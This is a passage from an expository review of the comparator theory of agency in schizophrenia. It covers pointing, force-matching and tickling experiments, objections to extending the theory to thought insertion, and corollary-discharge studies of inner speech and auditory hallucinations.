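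Most versions of the theory tie the sense of agency to the later comparison, between predicted and actual feedback. The earlier comparison can show that a command suits the goal, but not that the command caused what happened next. Frith, Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert nevertheless thought that delusions of control begin at the earlier stage. They noticed that these patients have no obvious problem controlling their movements, so their motor systems must have accurate predictions. They proposed that the predictions don't reach awareness, which leaves the patient unaware of having started the movement. Others think that the predictions are faulty.

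### A pointing movement with a rotated image

An example with invented numbers shows most easily what a faulty prediction would do. A woman points straight ahead. She cannot see her hand, but a screen shows a cursor in its place, and on some trials the experimenter rotates the cursor's path by 15 degrees.

Her forward model predicts the direction of her hand with a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 degrees, and she reads the cursor's direction with a typical error of 3 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the predicted and seen directions has a typical error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 degrees. If she concludes "that's not me" whenever the difference is more than 10 degrees, she will wrongly disown about 5 per cent of her unaltered movements and notice 84 per cent of the rotated ones.

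If the typical error of her prediction doubles to 8 degrees, the difference varies by √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5 degrees. The result depends on whether she keeps the same threshold.

| Typical error of the prediction | Threshold for "not me" | Own movements wrongly disowned | Rotated movements noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 10° | 5% | 84% |
| 8° | 10° | 24% | 72% |
| 8° | 17.1° | 5% | 40% |

With the old threshold, she disowns almost a quarter of her own movements, much like a patient with a delusion of control. If she becomes more tolerant to avoid this, she accepts most of the rotated movements as hers. A noisy prediction can therefore lead to either mistake.

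She may also want to know where her hand went. To get the most accurate estimate, she should weight each source of information by its reliability, which is one divided by the square of its typical error. The weight on vision is then

*w* = (1/σ²ᵥ) / (1/σ²ᵥ + 1/σ²ₚ),

where σᵥ is the typical error of vision and σₚ that of the prediction. With the good prediction, *w* is 0.64, so she will judge that her hand went 9.6 degrees towards the rotated cursor. With the poor one, *w* rises to 0.88 and the estimate to 13.2 degrees. The less she can rely on her own prediction, the more she believes the screen.

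Matthis Synofzik and colleagues found both effects in schizophrenia in 2010. Patients and matched healthy people pointed in a virtual-reality set-up that could rotate the image of the movement. The patients needed a larger rotation before they noticed it, and those with more severe delusions of outside influence needed the largest. In a second experiment, the rotation stayed constant and people indicated where they thought they had pointed. The patients' estimates shifted further towards the rotated image than those of the healthy people, and varied more.

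Their estimates were also more variable on trials with no image, and this variability was greatest in patients with stronger delusions of influence. That is probably the best evidence that their internal predictions are imprecise, because poor eyesight or too much trust in the screen cannot explain it. It is not conclusive, because people can also feel where their arm is, and a less reliable sense of its position could produce the same variability. *Aberrant sense of agency induced by delayed prediction signals in schizophrenia* uses computer modelling to suggest another possibility, that the predictions arrive late. Even a precise prediction would then fail to match the feedback at the right moment.

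### Touching and pressing

People find it hard to tickle themselves. On the comparator account, this is because the brain predicts the touch and turns down the sensation, an effect called sensory attenuation. If patients with passivity experiences predict their movements badly, their own touch should feel more like somebody else's.

In *The perception of self-produced sensory stimuli in patients with auditory hallucinations* (2000), Blakemore, Smith and colleagues tested this on people with schizophrenia, people with bipolar disorder or depression, and healthy volunteers. Each participant rated a touch on the left palm, which came either from a movement of their own right hand or from the experimenter. Healthy people, and patients who neither heard voices nor had passivity experiences, found their own touch less intense, less tickly and less pleasant than the experimenter's. Patients with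 either symptom rated the two touches about the same.

The difference was associated with patients' symptoms rather than their diagnosis, as a theory of passivity requires. But the experiment grouped patients who heard voices with patients who had passivity experiences, so it cannot show that a weak prediction leads to one symptom rather than the other. It also relied on ratings, and people may use rating scales differently.

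The force-matching task does not rely on participants' ratings. Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues devised it, and *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* describes the procedure. A motor presses a lever onto the participant's left index finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce that force, either by pressing the lever with their right index finger or by using a control that sets the motor's strength. People press too hard when they use their finger, because the force they apply to themselves feels weaker than it is.

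In 2005, the same researchers gave the task to 20 people with schizophrenia and 20 healthy volunteers, and excluded one person from each group who appeared to have misunderstood it. The target forces ranged from 0.5 to 2.75 newtons. On average, the excess over the target was 43.5 per cent of the force healthy volunteers applied and 27.5 per cent of the force patients applied. At those averages, a healthy volunteer would apply about 1.8 newtons to match a force of 1 newton, and a patient about 1.4. With the joystick, the two groups were equally accurate.

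This result is unusually convincing because the patients were more accurate than the healthy participants. Poor concentration or clumsiness would normally make them less accurate, and the joystick condition shows that they could feel and reproduce forces just as well as the healthy participants. All but one patient took medication, but dose was not significantly related to the effect. The experimenters selected patients by diagnosis, so the experiment does not link the effect to delusions of control. *Reduced sensory attenuation is related to aberrant interoceptive influences on intentional binding*, a newer study, also reports weaker attenuation in 33 patients than in 37 healthy people.

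Salamone, Enmalm and colleagues (2025), in *Altered processing of self-produced sensations in psychosis at cortical and spinal levels*, used ordinary stroking instead of levers. They compared 35 patients with psychotic disorders with 35 healthy people matched for age and sex. Participants stroked their own forearm, had it stroked by an experimenter, or stroked a pillow. Meanwhile, the experimenters touched the arm with fine filaments to find the lightest touch the participant could detect. This threshold differed less between self-touch and the experimenter's touch in patients than in healthy people. The timing of nerve signals in the spinal cord also differed less between the two kinds of touch in patients, so the abnormality is present well before a person judges who is touching them.

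The brain scans are harder to interpret. During self-touch, patients had more activity in the right superior temporal gyrus, an area above and behind the ear. *The neural network of sensory attenuation*, a meta-analysis of earlier scanning studies, found that a cluster including this area responds more to sensations with an outside cause than to self-produced ones. The patients' brains might therefore have been processing their own touch as somebody else's. But Salamone and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how brain activity changed from self-touch to other-touch. Patients also had stronger responses to touch in general, which alone may explain the extra activity during self-touch.

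Even the clearest touch results do not establish the cause. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control*, a 2026 review, describes a rival explanation in which the brain gives incoming sensations too much weight, so a normal prediction has less effect on what the person feels. Force matching cannot distinguish this from a weak prediction, because the patient would press more accurately in both cases.

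### Patients who accept too much

People with delusions of control disown movements they made, but in many experiments patients with schizophrenia claim movements they did not make.

In *Impaired sense of agency and associated confidence in psychosis* (2022), Krugwasser, Stern and colleagues had 30 patients and 30 healthy people move a hand while watching a virtual one. The virtual hand either copied the movement exactly or altered its timing or position. Participants judged whether the movement they saw was their own. On a standard scale where zero means guessing, their sensitivity was 0.76 for patients and 1.8 for healthy people. The patients were also more inclined to say the movement was theirs, whatever the size of the alteration.

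Healthy people were more confident when they were right. The patients were about as confident overall, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Krugwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the task was harder for the patients. They suggest that patients who get little help from motor prediction fall back on general reasoning, such as "I moved and I saw a movement, so it was probably me." In the pointing example, this would mean a higher threshold for judging "not me".

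The suggestion is reasonable, but it explains the laboratory result better than the symptom. A patient who reasons this way should also accept the movement of picking up a pen as their own. Defenders of the comparator can answer that the weight given to each cue changes with the situation, since a screen supplies a vivid image that patients can rely on, whereas at home they may have little besides a poor prediction. Nobody has yet tested this on movements that patients disown in daily life. Sensitivity in the virtual-hand task was unrelated to the severity of hallucinations and delusions, although 30 patients are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

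Tan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Agency in schizophrenia and autism*, reviewed 24 studies that compared people with schizophrenia to healthy people. All 24 found some difference, most often increased agency (ten studies). Reduced agency was less common, and the review links it to negative symptoms and passivity.

That last link would fit the comparator theory well, but it rests on three studies, one of which does not really support it. Among that study's 53 patients, agency was reduced to a similar degree in those who currently had passivity symptoms, those who had had them in the past and those who never had. The review also classifies the virtual-hand experiment as finding "reduced" agency, although its patients, who were worse at recognising their own movements, also claimed too many movements as theirs.

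Intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect, has given even less consistent results. Rossetti, Musco and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Sense of Agency in Schizophrenia*, report that earlier studies found it exaggerated, reduced or normal in patients, and that several failed to find the usual effect in healthy people. In their own experiment, 30 patients and 30 healthy people either pressed a light bulb's switch or let a motorised switch move their finger, then estimated how long the bulb took to light. Healthy people judged the delay shorter when they pressed the switch themselves, but patients did not. The difference between the groups remained after allowing for medication and for general errors in judging time. But only six of the patients had passivity symptoms when they took part, so the result is mostly about schizophrenia in general.

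### Errors that leave agency intact

On the comparator account, an action seems foreign when feedback does not match prediction. The account can still explain why people do not disown every action that fails, because missing a goal is a different error from failing to predict a movement. When a darts player misses the board, the arm has still moved as predicted, so the player does not suspect that somebody else threw the dart.

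Other cases are harder for the comparator model to explain. *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness* (Veillette, 2025) describes experiments in which people said one word but heard themselves say another through headphones. They often failed to notice, and when asked to repeat themselves, some repeated the word they had heard instead of the one they had spoken. A defender of the model could say that the comparator detected the error but that it stayed below the threshold for awareness, or that hearing outweighed a vague prediction. Both are possible, but with enough freedom to choose thresholds and weights, the model could fit almost any result.

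Another objection is that the comparator gives the wrong kind of signal. When prediction and feedback match, the error is zero, and it is unclear how an absence of error could produce a feeling of having done something. Christensen and Grünbaum make a similar point about touch experiments, where a better match is supposed to weaken the sensation but strengthen the sense of agency. The brain would need an extra step to get from one to the other, and nobody has proposed one. The best reply may be that people usually have no distinct feeling of agency, but take their movements to be their own by default and notice agency only when there is an error signal.

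In 2008 Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen argued that the comparator was being used to explain too much, and they explained the feeling of agency and the judgment of agency separately. In their account, the feeling depends on a weighted mixture of cues, including motor predictions, vision and the felt position of the limbs. The judgment also draws on the person's beliefs, intentions and circumstances. Mellor's patient may have had an odd feeling when the fingers picked up the pen, but the statement "I don't control them" expressed a judgment.

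This explains how patients can predict poorly and still claim too many movements as their own, since other cues and beliefs can outweigh a poor prediction. Veillette finds such accounts appealing but worries that researchers can apply the comparator where it works and add another cue whenever it fails. The rotated-pointing experiments partly answer this worry, because the weighting rule implied in advance that people with less reliable predictions would rely more on vision, and the patients did. Veillette's criticism would apply if researchers assigned the weights only after seeing the results.

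### Moving a finger without ringing a bell

Christensen and Grünbaum object that most of the experiments do not measure the sense of agency that the comparator was meant to explain. When someone presses a button, they distinguish the narrow sense of agency, which is over the finger, from the broad sense, which is over the doorbell or light it operates. Someone who turns a car key expects the engine to start after a moment, but that expectation comes from experience with cars. It is hard to see how a copy of the command to the hand could predict the sound of an engine. Experiments with tones, bulbs and images on screens mostly test the broad sense, so they do little to explain why a patient disowns the movement of a finger.

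Christensen and Grünbaum think there is a simpler explanation for the narrow sense of agency. The motor command, or a copy of it, may be enough to make a movement feel like one's own, without any comparison between predictions and feedback. To test this, they tried to get people to claim movements they had not made. If agency depends on predictions matching feedback, a well-placed passive movement should be able to fool people.

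Nine volunteers each rested one hand in a mechanical device and watched 400 lights. They had to lift their index finger as fast as possible when the light was green, which it was about 80 per cent of the time, and keep still when it was yellow. On half the trials, the device lifted the finger at about the moment the person would have lifted it. Electrodes recorded muscle activity, and after each light the volunteers reported whether they had moved the finger themselves.

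In 3,600 trials, volunteers claimed only 11 times to have moved on a yellow light when the muscle had been inactive, and not all of those errors were due to the device. The opposite mistake was more common: on 27 yellow-light trials, volunteers denied moving although their muscles had been active. In a second experiment, 14 people prepared to lift one finger and sometimes had to switch to another at the last moment, while the device lifted the finger they had first prepared. They almost never claimed that movement as their own.

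Christensen and Grünbaum think these results favour the simpler explanation, but accept that a failure to produce an illusion proves little. The first experiment has a particular weakness, because someone who correctly kept still on a yellow light may never have issued a command, and without a command the comparator has no prediction for the passive movement to match. The timing was also approximate, since the device could not be set to the exact moment when each person would have moved, and a small delay may have revealed that the movement was not their own.

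In Veillette's experiment on timing, participants prepared to move, and electrical stimulation of their muscles moved them slightly before they could do it themselves. A computer program adjusted the delay from trial to trial to find the point at which a participant would claim some movements but not others. People reliably said they had caused movements that the stimulation had produced. Claimed and unclaimed movements were otherwise the same, and the brain's early response to the stimulation predicted which ones a person would claim.

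So people can have a false sense of agency over a bare movement. Christensen and Grünbaum ask why it is so hard to produce, and timing is a plausible answer. But the result does not refute their simpler explanation, because the participants were about to move, and their own command may have been further advanced when the stimulation came later. Veillette instead concludes that the brain may identify its own movements partly by checking whether feedback arrives at the right time, without having to predict exactly what the feedback will be. An infant would need something like this, because it has to work out which sensations its movements cause before it can learn to predict them.

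### Why somebody else?

A failed prediction might explain why a movement feels strange, but not why the patient believes that an outside force produced it. People with anarchic hand, a condition that can follow damage to the frontal lobes, have a hand that reaches for nearby objects without their intending it. They feel no agency over these movements, but they usually say that the hand has a will of its own, not that somebody else is operating it.

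Frith (2005) suggests that patients with delusions of control do not feel in control of a movement, but also have an exaggerated sense of agency. This could lead them to conclude that someone else made the movement, since it seems deliberate but does not seem to be their own. The idea fits the many experiments in which patients see too much agency rather than too little. It would be more convincing if the same patients showed both abnormalities for the same movements.

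The two-factor view of delusions, developed by Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and others, holds that a delusion requires both an abnormal experience and a problem in how the person evaluates beliefs. The experience explains what the delusion is about. In delusions of control, a failure of motor prediction could produce this experience. The problem in evaluating beliefs explains why the person accepts a far-fetched explanation and keeps it when others object. The main reason for thinking that both factors are necessary is that some people have the experience without the delusion. For instance, certain patients with frontal-lobe damage lose their normal bodily response to familiar faces but do not believe that impostors have replaced their relatives, although other people who lose this response do.

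On this view, Mellor's patient would have had a disturbed experience of the fingers picking up the pen and some difficulty rejecting the idea of not being in control. There may be a hint of this second factor in the virtual-hand experiment, where patients with more severe hallucinations and delusions were worse at knowing when their judgments of agency were correct, even though their sensitivity was unrelated to their symptoms. But this result was exploratory, and Krugwasser and colleagues did not correct for the many correlations they examined.

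The second factor is still poorly defined. If patients were generally unable to reject implausible beliefs, they should believe all sorts of strange things, but many have only a few delusions on related themes. The view also explains little about why patients think of an outside agent in the first place.

Rossetti and colleagues favour a model in which imprecise motor predictions explain both the experience of being controlled and the stubbornness of the belief. In this model, the imprecise predictions leave much of the feedback from a movement unexplained, and these errors overload a second system that infers causes in the world at large. That system compensates by giving more weight to its existing expectations and less to incoming evidence, which makes hallucinations and delusions more likely.

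If that is right, people whose motor predictions are poor enough should tend to develop delusions. On the two-factor view, some of them may never do so. The 53-patient sample seems to favour the two-factor view, because agency was just as reduced in people who had never had passivity symptoms. But those people had schizophrenia and may have had other delusions, so the result doesn't clearly separate the two views. A better test would be to follow people with poor motor predictions from before they became ill and see which of them began to disown their movements.

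## Whether the comparator can be extended from moving to thinking

Frith wanted one explanation for the patient whose fingers seemed to pick up a pen on their own and the patient who believed Chris was putting thoughts into their mind. In his 1992 book he proposed that both had lost the ability to monitor their own intentions. He regarded thinking as a kind of action, which the brain checks against a prediction just as it checks a movement. If the check fails, the movement or thought no longer feels like the person's own doing.

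The proposal is simple, and many people found it persuasive. Campbell called it "the simplest theory which has any prospect of explaining the sense of agency". Gallagher (2004) quotes this remark in *Neurocognitive models of schizophrenia* and disagrees. He argues that a comparator might explain delusions of control but cannot explain thought insertion.

Vicente (2014), in *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech*, observes that psychologists apply the comparator theory to thought because they assume that thinking is an action. Some cite the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who called thinking our most complex motor act. Vicente also notes that some philosophers argue in the other direction, that thinking must be an action because the comparator seems to explain it. Neither argument gives an independent reason to believe that thoughts have commands and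 predictions behind them.

### What would be compared with what

Suppose a woman planning tomorrow's journey thinks that the 8.10 train would get her there by ten, and that she had better book a seat. Then the sentence "The piano needs tuning" comes to mind. Gallagher has drawn a diagram of Frith's model for thought, with a counterpart for each part of the model for movement. The diagram can be applied to this example.

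| Part of the model | Reaching for a pen | Planning the journey |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | To have the hand on the pen | To work out how to get there |
| Command | Signals to the muscles | Whatever generates the thought "I'll take the 8.10" |
| Efference copy | A copy of those signals | A copy of whatever generates the thought |
| Prediction | Where the hand will be and how it will feel | What she is about to think |
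| Feedback | Sight, touch and the felt position of the arm | The thought as it occurs to her |

In the diagram, a comparison made before the thought occurs provides the sense of agency, and a comparison with the thought that occurs provides the sense of ownership. If only the earlier comparison fails, a thought occurs in the person's own mind without seeming to be their doing. Gallagher interprets the case of the patient who heard from Chris this way. However, "whatever generates the thought" is a placeholder. Physiologists can record the signals that move an arm, but nobody has identified the equivalent signals for a thought.

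In Campbell's 1999 version, the comparator instead keeps a train of thought on course by unconsciously checking whether each thought is heading in the right direction. It would pass "I had better book a seat" and flag the sentence about the piano.

But the woman would treat that sentence as a stray thought of her own. A comparator that checks whether thoughts fit the plan gives the same signal for a stray thought as for an inserted one. It would also miss an inserted thought that fit the plan, for example if a patient experienced "Book a seat" as somebody else's idea. Such cases probably occur, since one patient said that her own thoughts might have the same content as the alien ones.

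Frith's version explains "Book a seat" better, because if the copy of the command went missing, the thought would seem foreign whatever it was about. However, the theory can distinguish the stray sentence about the piano from an inserted one only if the woman also issued a command for the stray sentence, without knowing it. That could be true, but so far there is no independent reason to believe it.

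### Intending a thought before having it

To intend to think "I'll take the 8.10", the woman must apparently already have the 8.10 in mind. Gallagher concludes that intending a thought is too much like thinking it to explain how the thought comes about, and the same seems true of predicting it. According to Vicente, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen developed this objection in 2007 by arguing that an intention is itself a thought or mental action. If every mental action needs an intention before it, that intention needs another, and so on without end.

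One reply is that intentions can be less specific than the thoughts they lead to. The woman can intend to work out which train to take without knowing the answer. The philosopher Joëlle Proust applies the comparator to cases like this, including trying to remember a name. A person can predict whether they will remember the name without having it in mind, and this is the prediction the comparator uses.

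This stops the regress for deliberate searches, but Vicente doubts that it covers simply having a thought. It also leaves the prediction very vague. If the woman expects only that some train will come to mind, "the 8.10" matches that expectation whether it seems to come from her or from Chris.

Campbell replies that the prediction is unconscious. An unconscious state that anticipates a thought need not amount to thinking it, so there is no regress. But he has to explain how the brain compares an unconscious prediction with a conscious thought, and what the comparison would be for.

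### What the check would be for

Checking movements is useful because somebody else can push a person's arm. Gallagher points out that nobody can push a thought into a person's mind in this way. People's thoughts are their own by default, so there was no evolutionary pressure for a mechanism to verify who is thinking them. Thinking also does not have to adjust to bumps and obstacles, as a reaching hand does.

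Campbell can answer that thoughts wander even when nobody interferes with them. Gallagher then presents him with a dilemma. If the comparison that keeps thoughts on course is conscious, the woman should be aware of every thought twice, once as predicted and once as it occurs, but nobody experiences thoughts this way. If the comparison is unconscious, it is unnecessary, because she can notice that her thoughts have drifted to the piano and bring them back to the trains.

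The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks. An unconscious mechanism corrects the woman's reach even though she can see for herself that her hand is about to miss the pen. Something in her brain must also register that her thoughts have drifted before she can notice it, and that process might be the comparator.

The brain has a reason to predict the results of movement that may not apply to thought. Frith (2005), in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, explains that the brain needs to predict the results of an action because sensory feedback arrives late. Langland-Hassan (2008), in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, cites corrections to a reach that happen within 200 to 300 milliseconds, too soon for sight or the felt position of the arm to have guided them. A thought does not have to pass through the muscles and senses, so if the brain can register it more or less directly,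 predicting it adds little.

Vicente mentions that checking thoughts may not need a purpose, since not every trait has to be useful. The brain might check thoughts only because it checks speech and much thinking is done in words.

### Commands for silent words

Vosgerau and Newen's main objection is that thinking has no motor-like commands. A reach for a pen takes time, and the brain can correct it on the way. But when someone thinks that the piano needs tuning, there is no plan of the thought to carry out step by step, and no halfway point at which the brain could adjust it.

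In 2012 Frith came to agree that having a thought involves no path of movement and no sensations, both of which the comparator seems to require. According to Vicente, he gave up the claim that his theory explains thought insertion.

The most promising way to defend extending the comparator to thinking is to look for the commands in inner speech. If the woman thinks about her seat by silently saying "I had better book", her brain may issue a command to produce those words, predict what they will be like and compare the prediction with the result. If so, every row of the table has a definite entry.

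Langland-Hassan suggests that even this may be more than the brain needs. He compares the brain to a film-editing system in which certain unwanted frames always follow an all-red frame. The system can delete those frames automatically, without comparing them with anything. Similarly, the brain could use a copy of the command to turn down the expected sensation directly, without first constructing a likeness of it. Such a filter would avoid Gallagher's worry about double awareness, because there would be no second version of the thought to be aware of. But it would still need a command and a sensation, so it could work only for thoughts in words or some other sensory form.

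Some thoughts may not involve inner speech. People in Russell Hurlburt's studies report having thoughts without any words or images. Even if all inserted thoughts are verbal, there is another problem. Comparator theorists usually say that inner speech is faint for the same reason that one's own touch feels weak, which is that the brain predicted it correctly. But patients often describe inserted thoughts as silent. If they are silent because the brain predicted the words, they should feel like the patient's own, and if the brain failed to predict the words, they should sound like somebody talking.

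Vicente considers whether inner speech is instead faint because it only simulates speaking. A silent sentence could then seem foreign, but the theory could no longer explain the voices some people hear as inner speech that the brain failed to turn down. A defender could also say that the brain turns inner speech down by degrees, so a partly predicted sentence might seem foreign without becoming loud. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone can measure the degree.

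### Why only some thoughts, and why Chris

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen objected in 2008 that a broken comparator should make all of a patient's thoughts seem alien. The simplest answer is that the comparator may be unreliable rather than broken. A noisy comparator would make only an occasional thought seem alien, just as a noisy prediction made the woman in the pointing example disown only some of her movements.

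But it would produce them at random, and inserted thoughts often have recurring themes. Vicente adds that we would then expect patients to disown many ordinary thoughts and accept many strange ones. A psychiatrist who answered Vicente's questionnaire said that the content is usually bizarre, unlike an everyday thought about going out to buy bread. This may partly reflect which thoughts patients mention to psychiatrists, since researchers have also described trivial or sensible inserted thoughts.

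The theory has more trouble explaining why a patient would attribute a thought to a particular person, such as Chris. Stephens and Graham objected that Frith had not explained why a patient would attribute a thought to another agent at all, instead of merely finding it strange. Frith later tried to fill this gap for delusions of control by suggesting that patients have an exaggerated sense of agency. He cited experiments in which intentional binding also occurred when people watched somebody else press a button, but not when a machine pressed it. Binding therefore seems to require an agent, but not a particular one. But the evidence that binding is exaggerated in schizophrenia is inconsistent, and exaggerated binding would still not explain why the patient names Chris.

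Christoph Hoerl thinks a theory of thought insertion only has to explain why patients do not regard the thought as theirs, because some patients never name a source. Vicente replies that for other patients the source seems to be part of the experience. They understand that a brain malfunction is the best explanation, but the thoughts still feel as if the FBI had put them there. Marc Jeannerod's theory of action includes a "who" system that assigns acts to oneself or to another agent. Such a system might explain why these thoughts seem to come from someone else, but nobody has worked out how it would apply to thoughts. If thought insertion is a persecutory delusion, as Langland-Hassan later proposed, suspicion of a particular person needs no special mechanism, and the comparator theory has less to explain.

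Culture may also contribute. Vicente cites Robert Barrett, who found nothing like thought insertion among the Iban, a people of Borneo who seem to think about thinking differently. If that is right, a faulty comparator is not enough to produce a report of thought insertion, because the person must also think of the mind as a place where somebody could put a thought.

### When the prediction is the command

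In *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, Lukitsch (2025) tries to restore a single account of moving and thinking. Lukitsch uses predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and works to reduce its prediction errors.

Frith's model has separate states for the command and the prediction, but in Lukitsch's a single state is both. The brain predicts that the hand will be on the pen, and this prediction drives the muscles until it comes true. In this model, predicting a thought and thinking it are therefore the same event. Gallagher was right that one cannot predict the thought "I'll take the 8.10" without thinking it, but this is not an objection to Lukitsch's model, because the model needs no earlier thought and produces no second copy for the thinker to be aware of.

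The sense of agency then comes from gradually overcoming prediction errors. Lukitsch gives the example of driving in heavy rain, where the driver must keep correcting the car and feels very much in control. On an empty motorway in good weather, driving becomes almost automatic and the feeling fades. In thinking, a vague anticipation, like the "protention" that Gallagher took from Husserl, becomes more precise. The woman may first sense that something is wrong with her plan, then that it has to do with the day of the week, and finally that the 8.10 does not run on Saturdays.

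A stray thought causes an error, but the error normally disappears as the person takes the thought in. The woman remembers that she meant to ring the piano tuner and goes back to her journey. Lukitsch suggests that in thought insertion the error persists, drawing on a proposal by Paul Fletcher and Frith that the brain in schizophrenia gives some errors too much weight. The brain then revises correct predictions, which makes them worse and creates more errors, until only a strange belief seems to explain them. Symptoms can be selective because the brain makes predictions everywhere, not in one special module, so the fault can affect some thoughts and spare others. This does not explain which thoughts the fault will affect.

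Lukitsch answers the regress, but in a way that leaves no obvious pair of things to compare. When a hand is reaching for a pen, the prediction is that the hand is on the pen, sight and touch indicate that it is not there yet, and the difference is the error. But if predicting a thought is the same as thinking it, the thought cannot fail to match the prediction. Lukitsch says that the vague anticipation turns into the precise thought rather than predicting it, which makes it even harder to see how the later thought could count as an error.

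When the woman discovers an error, such as having forgotten that it will be Saturday, she learns that her plan is bad, not that somebody else is thinking it. Metzinger raises a related doubt about the whole approach in *The Problem of Mental Action*. Mental action has no motor output to control and no sensory input that bodily movement could change, so it is unclear whether predictive processing can accommodate it.

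Obsessional thoughts are another difficulty, because they look like persistent prediction errors, yet people do not disown them. Lukitsch could say that a familiar obsession is unwelcome but well predicted, but the same would be true of a patient who has experienced thoughts as coming from Chris for years. Without a way to measure the prediction error of a thought, the account can fit either case. Lukitsch claims only to have shown that a unified account is conceptually possible, and leaves the question of whether it is true to experiments.

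### Experiments on mental acts

The evidence that comes closest to linking movement and thought is about imagined movement. Healthy people take longer to imagine a difficult movement than an easy one, in proportion to how long the real movements take. Frith reports that patients with delusions of control tend to take the same time whatever the difficulty, so their prediction seems to go wrong in a mental act that uses no muscles. But an imagined movement has a path and a duration, which a thought such as "The piano needs tuning" does not. People with parietal lobe damage also imagine movements abnormally but do not develop delusions of control.

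Lukitsch cites a 2021 experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues that found intentional binding for mental actions. This would give researchers a way to study agency over thinking without asking participants for a judgment. But binding would not settle whose thought it was, and it measures the link between an act and its effect, whereas patients with thought insertion disown the thought itself.

A more direct test would use patients who have thought insertion but no delusions of control. Frith's original theory implies that they should also predict their movements badly, even though they do not disown them. Synofzik's pointing task, with no image of the hand, would test this. If these patients pointed normally while patients with delusions of control did not, a single faulty mechanism could not explain both symptoms. Gallagher notes that some patients with thought insertion make mistakes about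 who caused a movement, but schizophrenia could cause both problems through separate mechanisms.

Normal pointing would not refute Lukitsch, who allows that separate brain systems might handle movement and thought as long as they work on the same principle. To test that account, researchers could interrupt patients at random moments and ask whether the current thought was their own, how unexpected it was when it arrived, and whether it still seemed out of place. If Lukitsch is right, inserted and stray thoughts should be about equally unexpected at first, but only the inserted ones should keep seeming out of place. Patients might call a thought out of place only because they had already decided it was not theirs, so researchers would also need a measure of the error that did not rely on patients' reports.

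## Hearing voices: inner speech and the signal that marks it as one's own

Researchers have come closest to such a measure with inner speech, silently talking to oneself. A silent word may involve a motor command, and it has something like a sound for the brain to predict. Inner speech may also be a source of the voices that people hear when nobody is speaking. According to *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations*, 60 to 80 per cent of people with schizophrenia and related disorders hear such voices.

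When people talk, the motor system sends a signal called a corollary discharge to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. The auditory cortex then responds less to the speaker's voice than to the same sounds from somebody else. If inner speech is speech without the movements, it should come with the same signal. The proposed explanation for hearing voices is that this signal fails, so the brain processes silent words like words from outside and the person hears someone talking.

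Feinberg proposed this in 1978, but many people credit Frith. Feinberg complained about this in a letter to *Psychiatric Times*, where he explained that his theory came from asking how people recognise unbidden thoughts as their own, even when the thoughts torment them. He concluded that the brain must have a system for telling its own activity from the effects of the outside world, and that this system is defective in schizophrenia. But if Gallagher is right that people take their thoughts to be their own by default, they might not need a signal to recognise them.

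### A smaller response to one's own voice

From about 2001, Judith Ford and Daniel Mathalon tested the idea in experiments. They measured the N1, a brief dip in voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up about a tenth of a second after a sound begins. Louder sounds produce a larger N1. In their "Talking" task, people repeatedly say "ah" and later listen to a recording of themselves. The sounds are the same, but the N1 is smaller while they talk than while they listen.

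The brain seems to predict how the voice will sound, not only that there will be one. In *Error-dependent modulation of speech-induced auditory suppression for pitch-shifted voice feedback*, 22 people heard their own voices as they spoke, sometimes with the pitch altered. The auditory response was suppressed most for the normal voice, and less or not at all for altered ones.

Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, count more than a dozen "Talking" studies in which people with schizophrenia, or young people at high risk of it, showed less of this reduction. This looks like the effect of a weak corollary discharge, which should make patients respond too strongly while speaking. But the reduction is the difference between the response while speaking and the response to a recording, so a weak response to the recording would also make it smaller. Tan, Jia and colleagues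 (2025), in *Impaired Speaking-Induced Suppression Predicts Degraded Agency and Hallucination Severity in Schizophrenia*, compared 28 patients with 28 healthy people, using the magnetic counterpart of the N1. The groups did not differ while speaking, but the patients responded less to the recording, which made their reduction smaller.

Patients with a smaller difference had more severe hallucinations (*r* = −0.38), so the measure is related to the symptom. But a weak response to recorded sounds could reflect a more general problem with hearing, so it isn't direct evidence that patients fail to damp their own speech.

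### Thinking "ba" while hearing "ba"

Inner speech makes no sound and produces no measurable N1 of its own. So researchers play a real sound while a person is speaking silently and test whether the inner speech changes the N1 response to that sound.

Ford and Mathalon asked people to repeat sentences such as "That was really stupid" in their heads while short sounds played. Healthy people had a smaller N1 response to the sounds than when they only listened, but patients with schizophrenia did not. Swiney and Sousa (2014), in *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, point out that the auditory cortex also responds less to a new sound when it is already busy. Ford and her colleagues had themselves used this to explain why patients had a small N1 when they only listened, since undamped inner speech might be keeping the auditory cortex busy. A small N1 could therefore mean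 either that the brain had damped the inner speech or that it had failed to.

Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, designed a task that largely avoids this problem.

1. The participant learns which syllable to say silently throughout a block of trials, "ba" or "bi".
2. On each trial, a line moves across a screen towards a fixed line and reaches it after 3.75 seconds.
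3. At that moment, the participant silently says the syllable, imagining the movements of the mouth without making them.
4. At the same moment, headphones play a man's voice saying "ba" or "bi", each on half the trials and in random order.
5. Electrodes record the N1 to the man's voice.

In other blocks, participants only listened. Among 42 healthy people, the N1 was smaller when the silent syllable matched the one they heard than when it differed or when they only listened. A mismatched silent syllable had no detectable effect.

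The comparison between matching and differing syllables is the most informative because participants did exactly the same thing on both kinds of trial and could not know which syllable was coming. Neither attention nor a generally busy auditory cortex therefore explains the difference. Narrower interference might explain it, if imagining "ba" occupies the same cells that respond to hearing it. The effect also depends on timing, since it disappeared in a later experiment when the sound came a few hundred milliseconds before or after the silent syllable. *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram* also reports the matching effect in a larger group of 129 healthy people.

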